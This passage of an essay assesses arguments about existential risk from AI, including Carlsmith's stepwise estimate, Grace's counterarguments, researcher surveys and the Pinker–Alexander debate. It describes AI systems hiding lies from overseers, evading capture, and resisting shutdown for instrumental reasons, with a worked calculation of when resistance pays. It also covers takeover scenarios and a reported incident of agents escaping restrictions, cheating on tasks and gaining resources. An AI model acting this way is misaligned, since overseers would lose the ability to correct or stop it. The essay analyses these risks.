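He had also become more pessimistic about researchers' chances of correcting their mistakes. When he replied to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he expected researchers to have years to work with fairly advanced systems and learn from what went wrong. In 2025 he wrote that the best available plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve alignment, in a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures". This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument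 that researchers get only one try.

Carlsmith never claimed much precision. In 2021 his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is 10% to 20%, calls anyone's estimate "a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The steps are more useful than the total because a critic can point to the step that seems wrong.

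### Would early failures be a warning?

The best reason for optimism about the fifth step is that people might get "warning shots", by which Carlsmith means attempts to seek power by systems weak enough for people to catch and correct. Weaker systems are also worse at judging when they will get caught. If alignment is failing, early systems will therefore probably lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission while people can still control them.

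One incident could lead to much broader changes, such as product recalls or a government ban on a whole class of systems. People have held back from technologies before. Carlsmith noted that accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

Carlsmith still thought relying on warnings was too optimistic, partly because they can be ambiguous. Like MIRI, he worried that penalising a system for lying might only teach it to hide its lies. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will catch, so visible failures may become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Engineers might then conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence.

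Warnings may also come too late. A system that can work out why power is useful may soon be able to work out how to avoid getting caught, so the period of clumsy attempts to gain power could be short or never happen. If AI improves quickly, researchers will have little time to act on any warnings they do get.

People may fail to act on even a clear, early warning. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse.

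Soares expected people to squander any warning. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics were defending that research, whereas AI has much richer defenders. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before governments regained control by turning off the internet, and expected research bans and even threats of war to follow. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of that much destruction but no more.

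The historical cases support both sides. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn other fuels, while a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals, so Soares's comparison may fit AI better. But his last reply depends on AI going quickly from fairly harmless to unstoppable. If its abilities grow gradually, serious but survivable failures become more likely, and his pessimism would then depend on people ignoring them.

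### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is sound mathematics. For any three claims,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Critics of the method object to the probabilities people tend to assign to the steps, a mistake Soares calls the "multi-stage fallacy". Someone who wants to be reasonably uncertain will put each step at around 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, while three multiply to 12.5%, so the answer depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Soares thinks the later probabilities should usually be much higher, because whatever made the early steps come true probably makes the later ones likely too.

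Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In a competent world, the fourth step has a 30% chance and the fifth 10%. In an incompetent world, the chances are 90% and 80%. The averages are 60% and 45%, which multiply to 27%. But the fourth step, a trillion dollars of damage, would itself be evidence that the world is incompetent. Once it has happened, the chance of the fifth step is 62.5%, so the correct product is 60% times 62.5%, or 37.5%.

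Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he was already used to the longer version and had tried to make his numbers consistent. Soares's own figures are a better test. He gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, and got 69% when he tried all six. Splitting the argument into six steps lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%.

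The largest part of that gap comes from the last of the three steps, the claim that misaligned systems, once in use, will disempower humanity. This step combines the fourth, fifth and sixth steps of the longer version. Carlsmith's total would rise to 22% if he adopted Soares's 95% for this step alone, and Soares's would fall to 16% if he adopted Carlsmith's 20%. They also disagree about alignment, but to a lesser degree.

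Soares also objects that Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as requiring every step to go wrong, so that one thing going right is enough for survival. He sketches an argument with the opposite structure, in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions are given probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, and that some arguments do have several parts. Catastrophe requires, at a minimum, that someone builds the AI and that people then lose to it.

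*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that the report focuses on avoiding a catastrophe when it should focus on reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Containing one dangerous system would not achieve that if others kept appearing.

Yudkowsky was harsher in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He called the 5% estimate a product of the fallacy and complained that it was based on only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another commenter pointed out that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system. Raising that probability to 100% would only increase the overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%.

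### Katja Grace's gaps

By contrast, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), lists gaps that might make catastrophe less likely. She was answering a simpler argument than Carlsmith's, in which superhuman AI will have goals, the goals will be bad, and AI with bad goals will take control of the future. She questions whether AI's goals would make it dangerous in the first place, and most of her doubts about a takeover are about whether people could stop it.

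Grace argues that a system can pursue an aim without pursuing it relentlessly. For example, it might plan ways to make Walmart more profitable without trying to manipulate everyone's brains. Companies have a reason to prefer such systems, because relentless ones would cause trouble for their users too. She also suggested that demand might be mostly for tools like the image generator DALL-E. That suggestion is now out of date, since companies train models to carry out long tasks, but her point about relentlessness is still valid.

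Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out one human value, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replied that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI trained on photographs almost never does. The comparison does not apply to a system that only pretends to share its trainers' values, and she accepted that such a system's real values could be almost anything.

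She doubts that AI would take over, first because people owe most of their power to society. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so a system somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to match it alone. AI systems may also lack money, legal rights and trust, which people can choose to withhold. If AI at first does only a tiny share of the world's thinking, people would gain long experience of dealing with its attempts to seize power.

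These are reasons to assign a lower probability to Carlsmith's fifth step. They are strongest when there are only a few AI systems, each slightly more capable than people, and they weaken as the systems become more numerous and more capable. They also depend on people continuing to withhold power from AI, and the story of the chimpanzees gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Some of Grace's other doubts about a takeover are about whether danger arises. There may be little room to improve on human performance at some tasks, such as long-range weather forecasting. Taking over the world might also require so many resources that, for most goals, an AI would never try it.

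Grace's last objection is that the same argument would make corporations an existential threat. They are powerful, seek more power and have goals that differ from humanity's, yet people mostly keep them under control. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, and says that if this difference matters, the argument about AI should mention it. Carlsmith had mentioned it, noting that human abilities constrain corporations and human values guide them. Employees can refuse an order or report a crime, which makes a corporation easier to stop than an AI system that does not need employees.

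Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Carlsmith could agree, because he already allows for many of her gaps by giving the third and fifth steps each a 60% chance of being false. The gaps are a bigger problem for Soares, who would have to fill nearly all of them to justify his 95% estimate.

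## Surveys of AI researchers on danger and loss of control

Unlike Carlsmith, Soares and Katja Grace, most AI researchers have not spent years thinking about the risk. Grace's project AI Impacts has surveyed their expectations several times since 2016. Its newest results, published in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are from 2024 and cover people who had published at leading AI venues. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites this figure to rebut the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. The survey also found that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

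The "over half" figure may depend on wording, because AI Impacts asks the extinction question in several ways. In the 2023 edition, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41% to 51% across three versions, and only the version about people's inability to control AI exceeded half. Alexander does not say which version the 2024 figure comes from. If it comes from the control version, opinion had barely changed in a year.

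### "AI advances" and "inability to control"

For the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one randomly chosen version of the extinction question. The versions described the same catastrophe but named its cause differently.

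| Cause named in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 1,321 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 661 |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 655 |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from an inability to control advanced AI is one type of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than all types combined. A government or a terrorist group could also cause the catastrophe with AI that obeys every order. If AI had a 16% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and loss of control accounted for three quarters of that chance, the right answer to the control question would be 12%.

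Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce groups with similar opinions, so the gap has to come from the wording or from chance. Chance is unlikely because the 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large), and the much smaller 2022 survey has a gap in the same direction.

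The medians overstate the gap. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small share of them move from 5% to 10%. The mean rises by only a fifth.

The control wording may have raised the answers by describing how things could go wrong, which makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found elsewhere that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely that was to cause extinction. Others may have thought that "AI advances" did not cover human failures.

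Whatever the reason for the gap, it is not evidence that researchers think loss of control is more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Still, half the respondents to the control question answered 10% or more, while someone confident that people could always stop a dangerous AI would have answered close to zero.

### How stable are the probabilities?

Another wording effect in the same survey is larger. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes 9% on average. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, largely the same people gave averages between 14% and 19%. The 9% should if anything have been the higher figure, because respondents were told to assume that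 very capable AI exists. Having to leave room for good outcomes probably lowered it. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to how the question was framed. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

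The most extreme example comes from a different study, in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. When the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates were almost a million times lower. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this result has appeared only once. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If comparing AI with other risks made estimates fall so sharply, one would expect these researchers' numbers to be lower.

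Some critics conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has more sympathy for this view than most people equally worried about AI, because science works by establishing facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand. But Cotra also thinks this makes science slow to reach the truth. Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to show that this is false, though not to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one.

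### Who answers

A response rate of 15% could bias the results if worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about these outcomes. The comparison does not rule out every bias, but it makes it hard to attribute the overall median to a few activists.

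*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the "AI advances" question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, although the two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart.

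Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Grace points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. That helps with the effect of question order, but a respondent who has never considered extinction may still take the question as a hint that the risk is at least a few per cent.

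### What the extinction questions leave out

None of the extinction questions separates the chance that danger arises from the chance that people fail to stop it, but a few of AI Impacts' other questions relate to one or the other.

Respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Large majorities expected some systems to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals (82%) and to surprise people often (69%). The only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not was "take actions to attain power", the behaviour on which Carlsmith's argument depends.

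The researchers were more pessimistic about whether users would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice, which would help people notice danger. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not to be possible in 2028. Without knowing those reasons, people could still catch a dangerous system by watching what it does, but they would have less evidence.

AI Impacts also asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not measure a trend. They also do not predict whether a slowdown will happen. AI Impacts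 told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", which removes the rivalry that could prevent one.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked directly about the off switch. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents were mainly academics, with some engineers and a handful of AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They rated nine statements that Field had based on objections AI experts raised in earlier interviews.

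Thirty-five percent of respondents agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On average, academics and engineers leaned slightly towards disagreement, while the safety researchers were close to "strongly disagree". Because of the word "always", a person could reject the statement and still expect the off switch to work nearly every time. The result suggests that many experts do not regard the off switch as a guarantee, but it does not give a probability that it would fail.

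Respondents who trusted that AI could be switched off also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed) and that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%). Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

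Each of these labels combines a view about how dangerous AI is with a view about whether it can be stopped. The two views often go together, but people who combine them differently fit neither of Field's camps. For example, someone might expect AI agents that have bad goals but are easy to switch off, or AI tools that people depend on too much to give up.

The camps are also less separate than their labels make them sound. Field identified them by looking for statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and counted correlations as weak as 0.25. This shows which beliefs tend to go together, but it doesn't show that every expert belongs to one camp. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% held both views.

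### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For "instrumental convergence", the technical name for MIRI's point that a system has reason to keep running whatever its goal is, the share was 63%. Another 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly presents as the share who had heard of it.

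Respondents who knew the ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is thin. The 15% is only three or four people, and the familiar group probably includes most of the safety researchers, who chose their field because they were worried. Field's own experiment is also evidence against this explanation. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings did not clearly change respondents' opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but we would expect some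 effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI and had them discuss it for weeks. The worried participants were specialists in the subject. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

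The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. This question covered large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so the comparison is not exact. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

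Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This weakens any argument that the risk is low because progress will be slow. It does not weaken the argument that people will keep control even if progress is fast.

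### Expertise in AI and expertise in institutions

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may have no special skill at forecasting, or at judging the non-technical influences on AI. This matters more for the failure-to-stop claim than for the capability claim. Machine-learning researchers know a good deal about whether training might produce a system that hides its aims, but their expertise does not qualify them to predict how institutions will behave, such as whether a company would shut down its most profitable product on ambiguous evidence or whether two rival governments could agree to a halt.

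People who study institutions are not obviously more reassuring than AI researchers. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports foreign policy experts' predictions of how AI and its governance would develop by 2035. The experts disagreed about most things, but almost all thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Their agreement supports concern about a failure to hold back AI development, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an operator could shut down one dangerous system, which depends on engineering that few foreign policy experts know well.

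## The 2026 exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about AI doom in the autumn of 2026. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who writes books on language, human nature and progress, and Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Neither is an expert in machine learning or government. Pinker's best-known objections are about what AI will be like, but his points about safeguards and AI's dependence on people matter more for the failure-to-stop claim.

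### The letters and the essay

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence and called Alexander brilliant, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. According to the letter's subtitle, the dangers of AI are real, but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

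Those two views are compatible. Anna, in the earlier example, expected AI to become dangerous but thought a catastrophe unlikely because she trusted people to contain it. Pinker relies on similar trust, but he also doubts that AI would behave as the scenarios require.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that debates are bad for truth-seeking but said he had wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He had earlier accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, or that those who fear it cannot be trusted because they live unconventionally. Pinker denied making personal attacks. Whoever is right, the motives of people who believe a claim are not evidence about AI or about anyone's ability to stop it.

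Pinker's essay of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the story of human extinction from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI waits until alignment appears solved. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and spreads factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

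Pinker remarks that the scenario had given 2027 as its most likely year, and that 2027 was then about six weeks away. This is misleading, because 2027 was the most likely year for someone to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The passage Pinker quotes puts the killing three years later. Those years matter because the story is mostly about people failing to stop the AI. They fail to notice its goals, and by the time it acts they have let it build an industrial economy.

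Alexander does not think this ending is likely. Pinker puts Alexander's published estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Even at the higher figure, survival is twice as likely as extinction. The lower figure comes from *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post in which Alexander listed his beliefs after someone misrepresented them. The higher one comes from a 2023 post on why he was less of a doomer than some other people.

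Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice. Carlsmith had admitted that his own estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. But someone whose estimate moves between 20% and 33% still disagrees with someone who says 0.1%, and a confident low number is no better founded than a high one. Pinker's objection is a good reason not to take the exact figures seriously, but it doesn't weaken the capability claim or the failure-to-stop claim.

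Pinker made a broader complaint about method in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), remarks published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He said that people worried about AI build a long chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". If the links are doubtful, both factors in the risk should be lower. But Carlsmith's argument is such a chain, and after discounting every link he still put the risk at about 5%. That is a reason to be less certain than Yudkowsky, but a 5% chance of losing the future is not preposterous.

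### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In the letter, Pinker first argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power. He says people imagine a line running from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He objects that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

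Alexander answers that his argument doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will pass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level. MIRI begins its case with the same point.

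Alexander also holds Pinker's past predictions against him. In June 2022 both men joined an argument about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published part of it as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalled that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome this, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the question easily, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the models would improve exponentially, after noting that they could not work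 out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon.

This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's sense of where AI progress will stop. But it does not refute the idea that intelligence is a collection of separate skills, since all the skills could have improved at the same time.

On that point, Alexander also cites *g*, the general factor psychologists use to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Pinker has written about it himself. Researchers have since found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander adds that, across generations of AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without special training in either.

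The AI evidence for a single faculty of intelligence is weaker than it looks, because later models are larger and have trained on more data, so all the skills that benefit from size and data will improve together. Richer countries likewise have better hospitals and better railways, though nobody thinks a single faculty produces both. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that fights over *g* may have led people to imagine one linear scale for all species and machines. But Alexander's forecast doesn't need such a scale. If the skills that matter all improve as models grow, it makes little difference to the forecast whether a single intelligence lies behind them.

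Pinker's point about unevenness is stronger. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that did much worse on a simple sum about picking kiwis when someone added that five of the kiwis were rather small. Those models are now well out of date, but a machine's strengths still need not match a person's. An AI that was poor at handling kitchen equipment but superb at breaking into computers could be very dangerous, though an AI with odd gaps in its abilities might make mistakes that exposed it.

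The unevenness argument is therefore mainly an objection to the capability claim, because an AI with uneven skills may lack the particular ones that would make it dangerous. It also gives some reason to hope that people could catch a dangerous system, but only if the system is weak in the skills it needs for hiding.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The rest of Pinker's first argument, that thinking cannot replace observation and experiment, is harder to dismiss, because comparing GPT generations does not answer it. GPT-9 might design a better drug trial than any person could, but it would still have to wait to see how the patients responded.

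Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, works out this objection more fully in *2023*, an essay subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". He concedes much more than Pinker does about progress, and expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. But he is skeptical about how much such machines could do by thinking alone.

Ball imagines a baby destined for an IQ of 1,000 growing up in ancient Greece with Aristotle as its teacher. He doubts that it would invent all of modern science, because most of science cannot be deduced from first principles. He also imagines a dry planet about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He thinks no intelligence could say exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years without waiting to see. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this "computational irreducibility", meaning that the results of some processes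 cannot be worked out faster than by letting them run. Ball thinks that cells, ecosystems and economies are often like this.

A machine also can't access some knowledge because nobody has published it or could publish it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, has legally protected secrets, as well as know-how that no single employee possesses. A takeover would require capital, unpublished knowledge and success in many unpredictable systems, some of them under human oversight. Ball concludes that even a misaligned AI with no safeguards would fail.

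This objection bears on both claims. If an AI could not take over even unopposed, then under the two-factor formula the danger never arises. If it could take over only after years of experiments and fundraising, the danger might arise, but people would have time to notice and intervene.

The best reply appears in the comments under Ball's essay. One reader pointed out that predicting the position of every lake is much harder than taking over the world. The takeover in *AI 2027* needs only ordinary politics, a large industrial build-out and biological weapons. Another reader argued that an AI would only have to gain power as a human dictator does, with much more skill at manipulation. Dictators have never been able to predict an economy exactly, and neither have the people who resist them. If complex systems are too hard to predict, that limits the people defending against an AI as well as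 the AI.

The reply is convincing against the claim that takeover needs godlike insight, but the first reader also conceded that a takeover would be unlikely if AI could not do every economically important job, including building the extremely complicated machines that print computer chips. Without those skills, an AI that got rid of people could not keep itself going. Ball and the reader therefore disagree about whether AI will learn to run an economy. People run economies without omniscience, so Ball's argument about lakes and rivers does not rule out AI doing the same. Ball separately doubts that AI will displace most human labour.

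Pinker misreads the thesis when he says superintelligence consists of "perfect omniscience". MIRI's lower bound was a small nation of very fast scientists, and MIRI conceded that experiments would slow them down. But some proponents have invited the misreading. Ball cites Yudkowsky's claims that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, and that it might design a nucleic acid sequence leading to molecular machines that could take over the world. Ball writes that if he thought AI could develop such machines overnight, he would support a ban on AI development too. His objection is strong against a sudden takeover of that kind, but much weaker against one that takes several years and uses existing technology.

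Ball's view of intelligence also leads him to reject the idea that alignment has to work on the first try. He expects people to "muddle through", producing many misaligned systems and improving their methods as they go. But he also considers a future model, which he calls Claude 10, that America's infrastructure and large organisations depend on so heavily that it is hard to imagine life without it. Its successor, Claude 11, would learn of this dependence from its training data, and Ball does not know how much harder that would make alignment.

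The caveat weakens his main argument more than he acknowledges. He expects a hostile AI to lack capital, inside knowledge and a place in the systems that people oversee. Claude 10 would have all three, because people had handed them over. That would be a failure to give up, and would require no scientific breakthrough by the machine.

### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate?

Pinker's other well-known objection is that doomers confuse intelligence with a wish for power. In the 2022 debate he ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". He argued more fully in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not determine what that end is. In his account, people want status and dominance because natural selection was a competition that favored those wants, and an AI that engineers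 design to be useful has not gone through that process.

This is sound as a point about motives, and most proponents agree with it. MIRI's forerunner dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction many years earlier. Commenters on the Alignment Forum's copy of the 2022 debate complained that Pinker had been arguing about AI for years without showing any familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the argument proponents actually rely on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it.

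An instrumental goal is worth pursuing because it helps achieve another goal. MIRI and Carlsmith argued that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a system whose goal is to cure malaria has as much reason to avoid being stopped as one whose goal is to make paperclips.

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an AI cares only about finishing a project. If it keeps running, the project has a 90% chance of success. If it accepts shutdown, somebody else may finish the work, with a 10% chance of success. Resistance works half the time, and when it fails, people scrap the project. Resisting then gives a 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, chance of success, compared with 10% for accepting shutdown, so the AI resists. If resistance worked only 5% of the time, it would give 4.5%, and the same AI would do better to let people turn it off. In general, such a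 system gains by resisting when

P(resistance works) > P(success if shut down) ÷ P(success if left running)

In this example the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. A system can cross it by becoming more capable, even if its goals stay the same.

The calculation also shows that the argument covers a wide range of aims but not all of them. A system whose only task is to summarise a document by noon gains nothing from running after noon. A system whose aim is to do whatever its operators currently want has no reason to resist when they want it to stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI that is uncertain about what people want, so that it would treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that it ought to stop. Engineers therefore have some choice about which aims to train for, but training may not reliably produce those aims, which is the alignment problem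 again.

The argument from instrumental goals is strong when applied to a system that plans far ahead and cares only about an outcome. It is weaker as a forecast about real AI because, as Katja Grace argued, training may produce systems that pursue their aims much less relentlessly. Avoiding shutdown also doesn't have to involve killing everyone. An AI can avoid shutdown by being useful, as the one in *AI 2027* does for most of the story. The conclusion that it would turn on people also requires assuming that it could get more of what it wants without them and that it could win.

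Some recent evidence fits the argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that escaped their restrictions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks, acquiring resources and internet access along the way. Nobody had intended to make them seek power. Some of them also sacrificed themselves, which would be odd if they had an instinct for survival but makes sense if they valued survival only as a means. The account comes from people who already believed the thesis, and acquiring extra resources to cheat on a task is a very small part of what a takeover would need.

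Pinker's objection to the capability claim is that greater intelligence will not by itself turn AI against people, which proponents already accept. The argument from instrumental goals bears on both claims. If it holds, an ordinary-looking aim is more likely to lead to danger, and people are less likely to stop the system because it has a reason to work against them. Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), a podcast episode released four days after Pinker's essay, asks whether greater intelligence comes "with a desire for power". A proponent can answer no and still expect a system to seek power as a means to its other goals.

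An AI would still need an aim that conflicts with what people want. In Robbins's summary, Alexander argues that AI can acquire goals its builders did not intend, by generalising wrongly from its training or by finding shortcuts to its rewards. Pinker answered some versions of this in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that weighing conflicting goals sensibly is part of intelligence. He mocked the idea of a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see that its makers would not want it to wreck the world for paperclips.

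That argument answers the worry that a machine will misunderstand its instructions, and language models have turned out to be good at grasping what people mean. But a system can understand an intention without sharing it. A good tax accountant, for example, knows what lawmakers were trying to achieve with a rule and may use that knowledge to find a loophole.

### Who makes the chips?

AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. According to Robbins, Pinker treats this dependence on people as protection against an apocalypse. Alexander, however, expects people to hand over the power to the machines.

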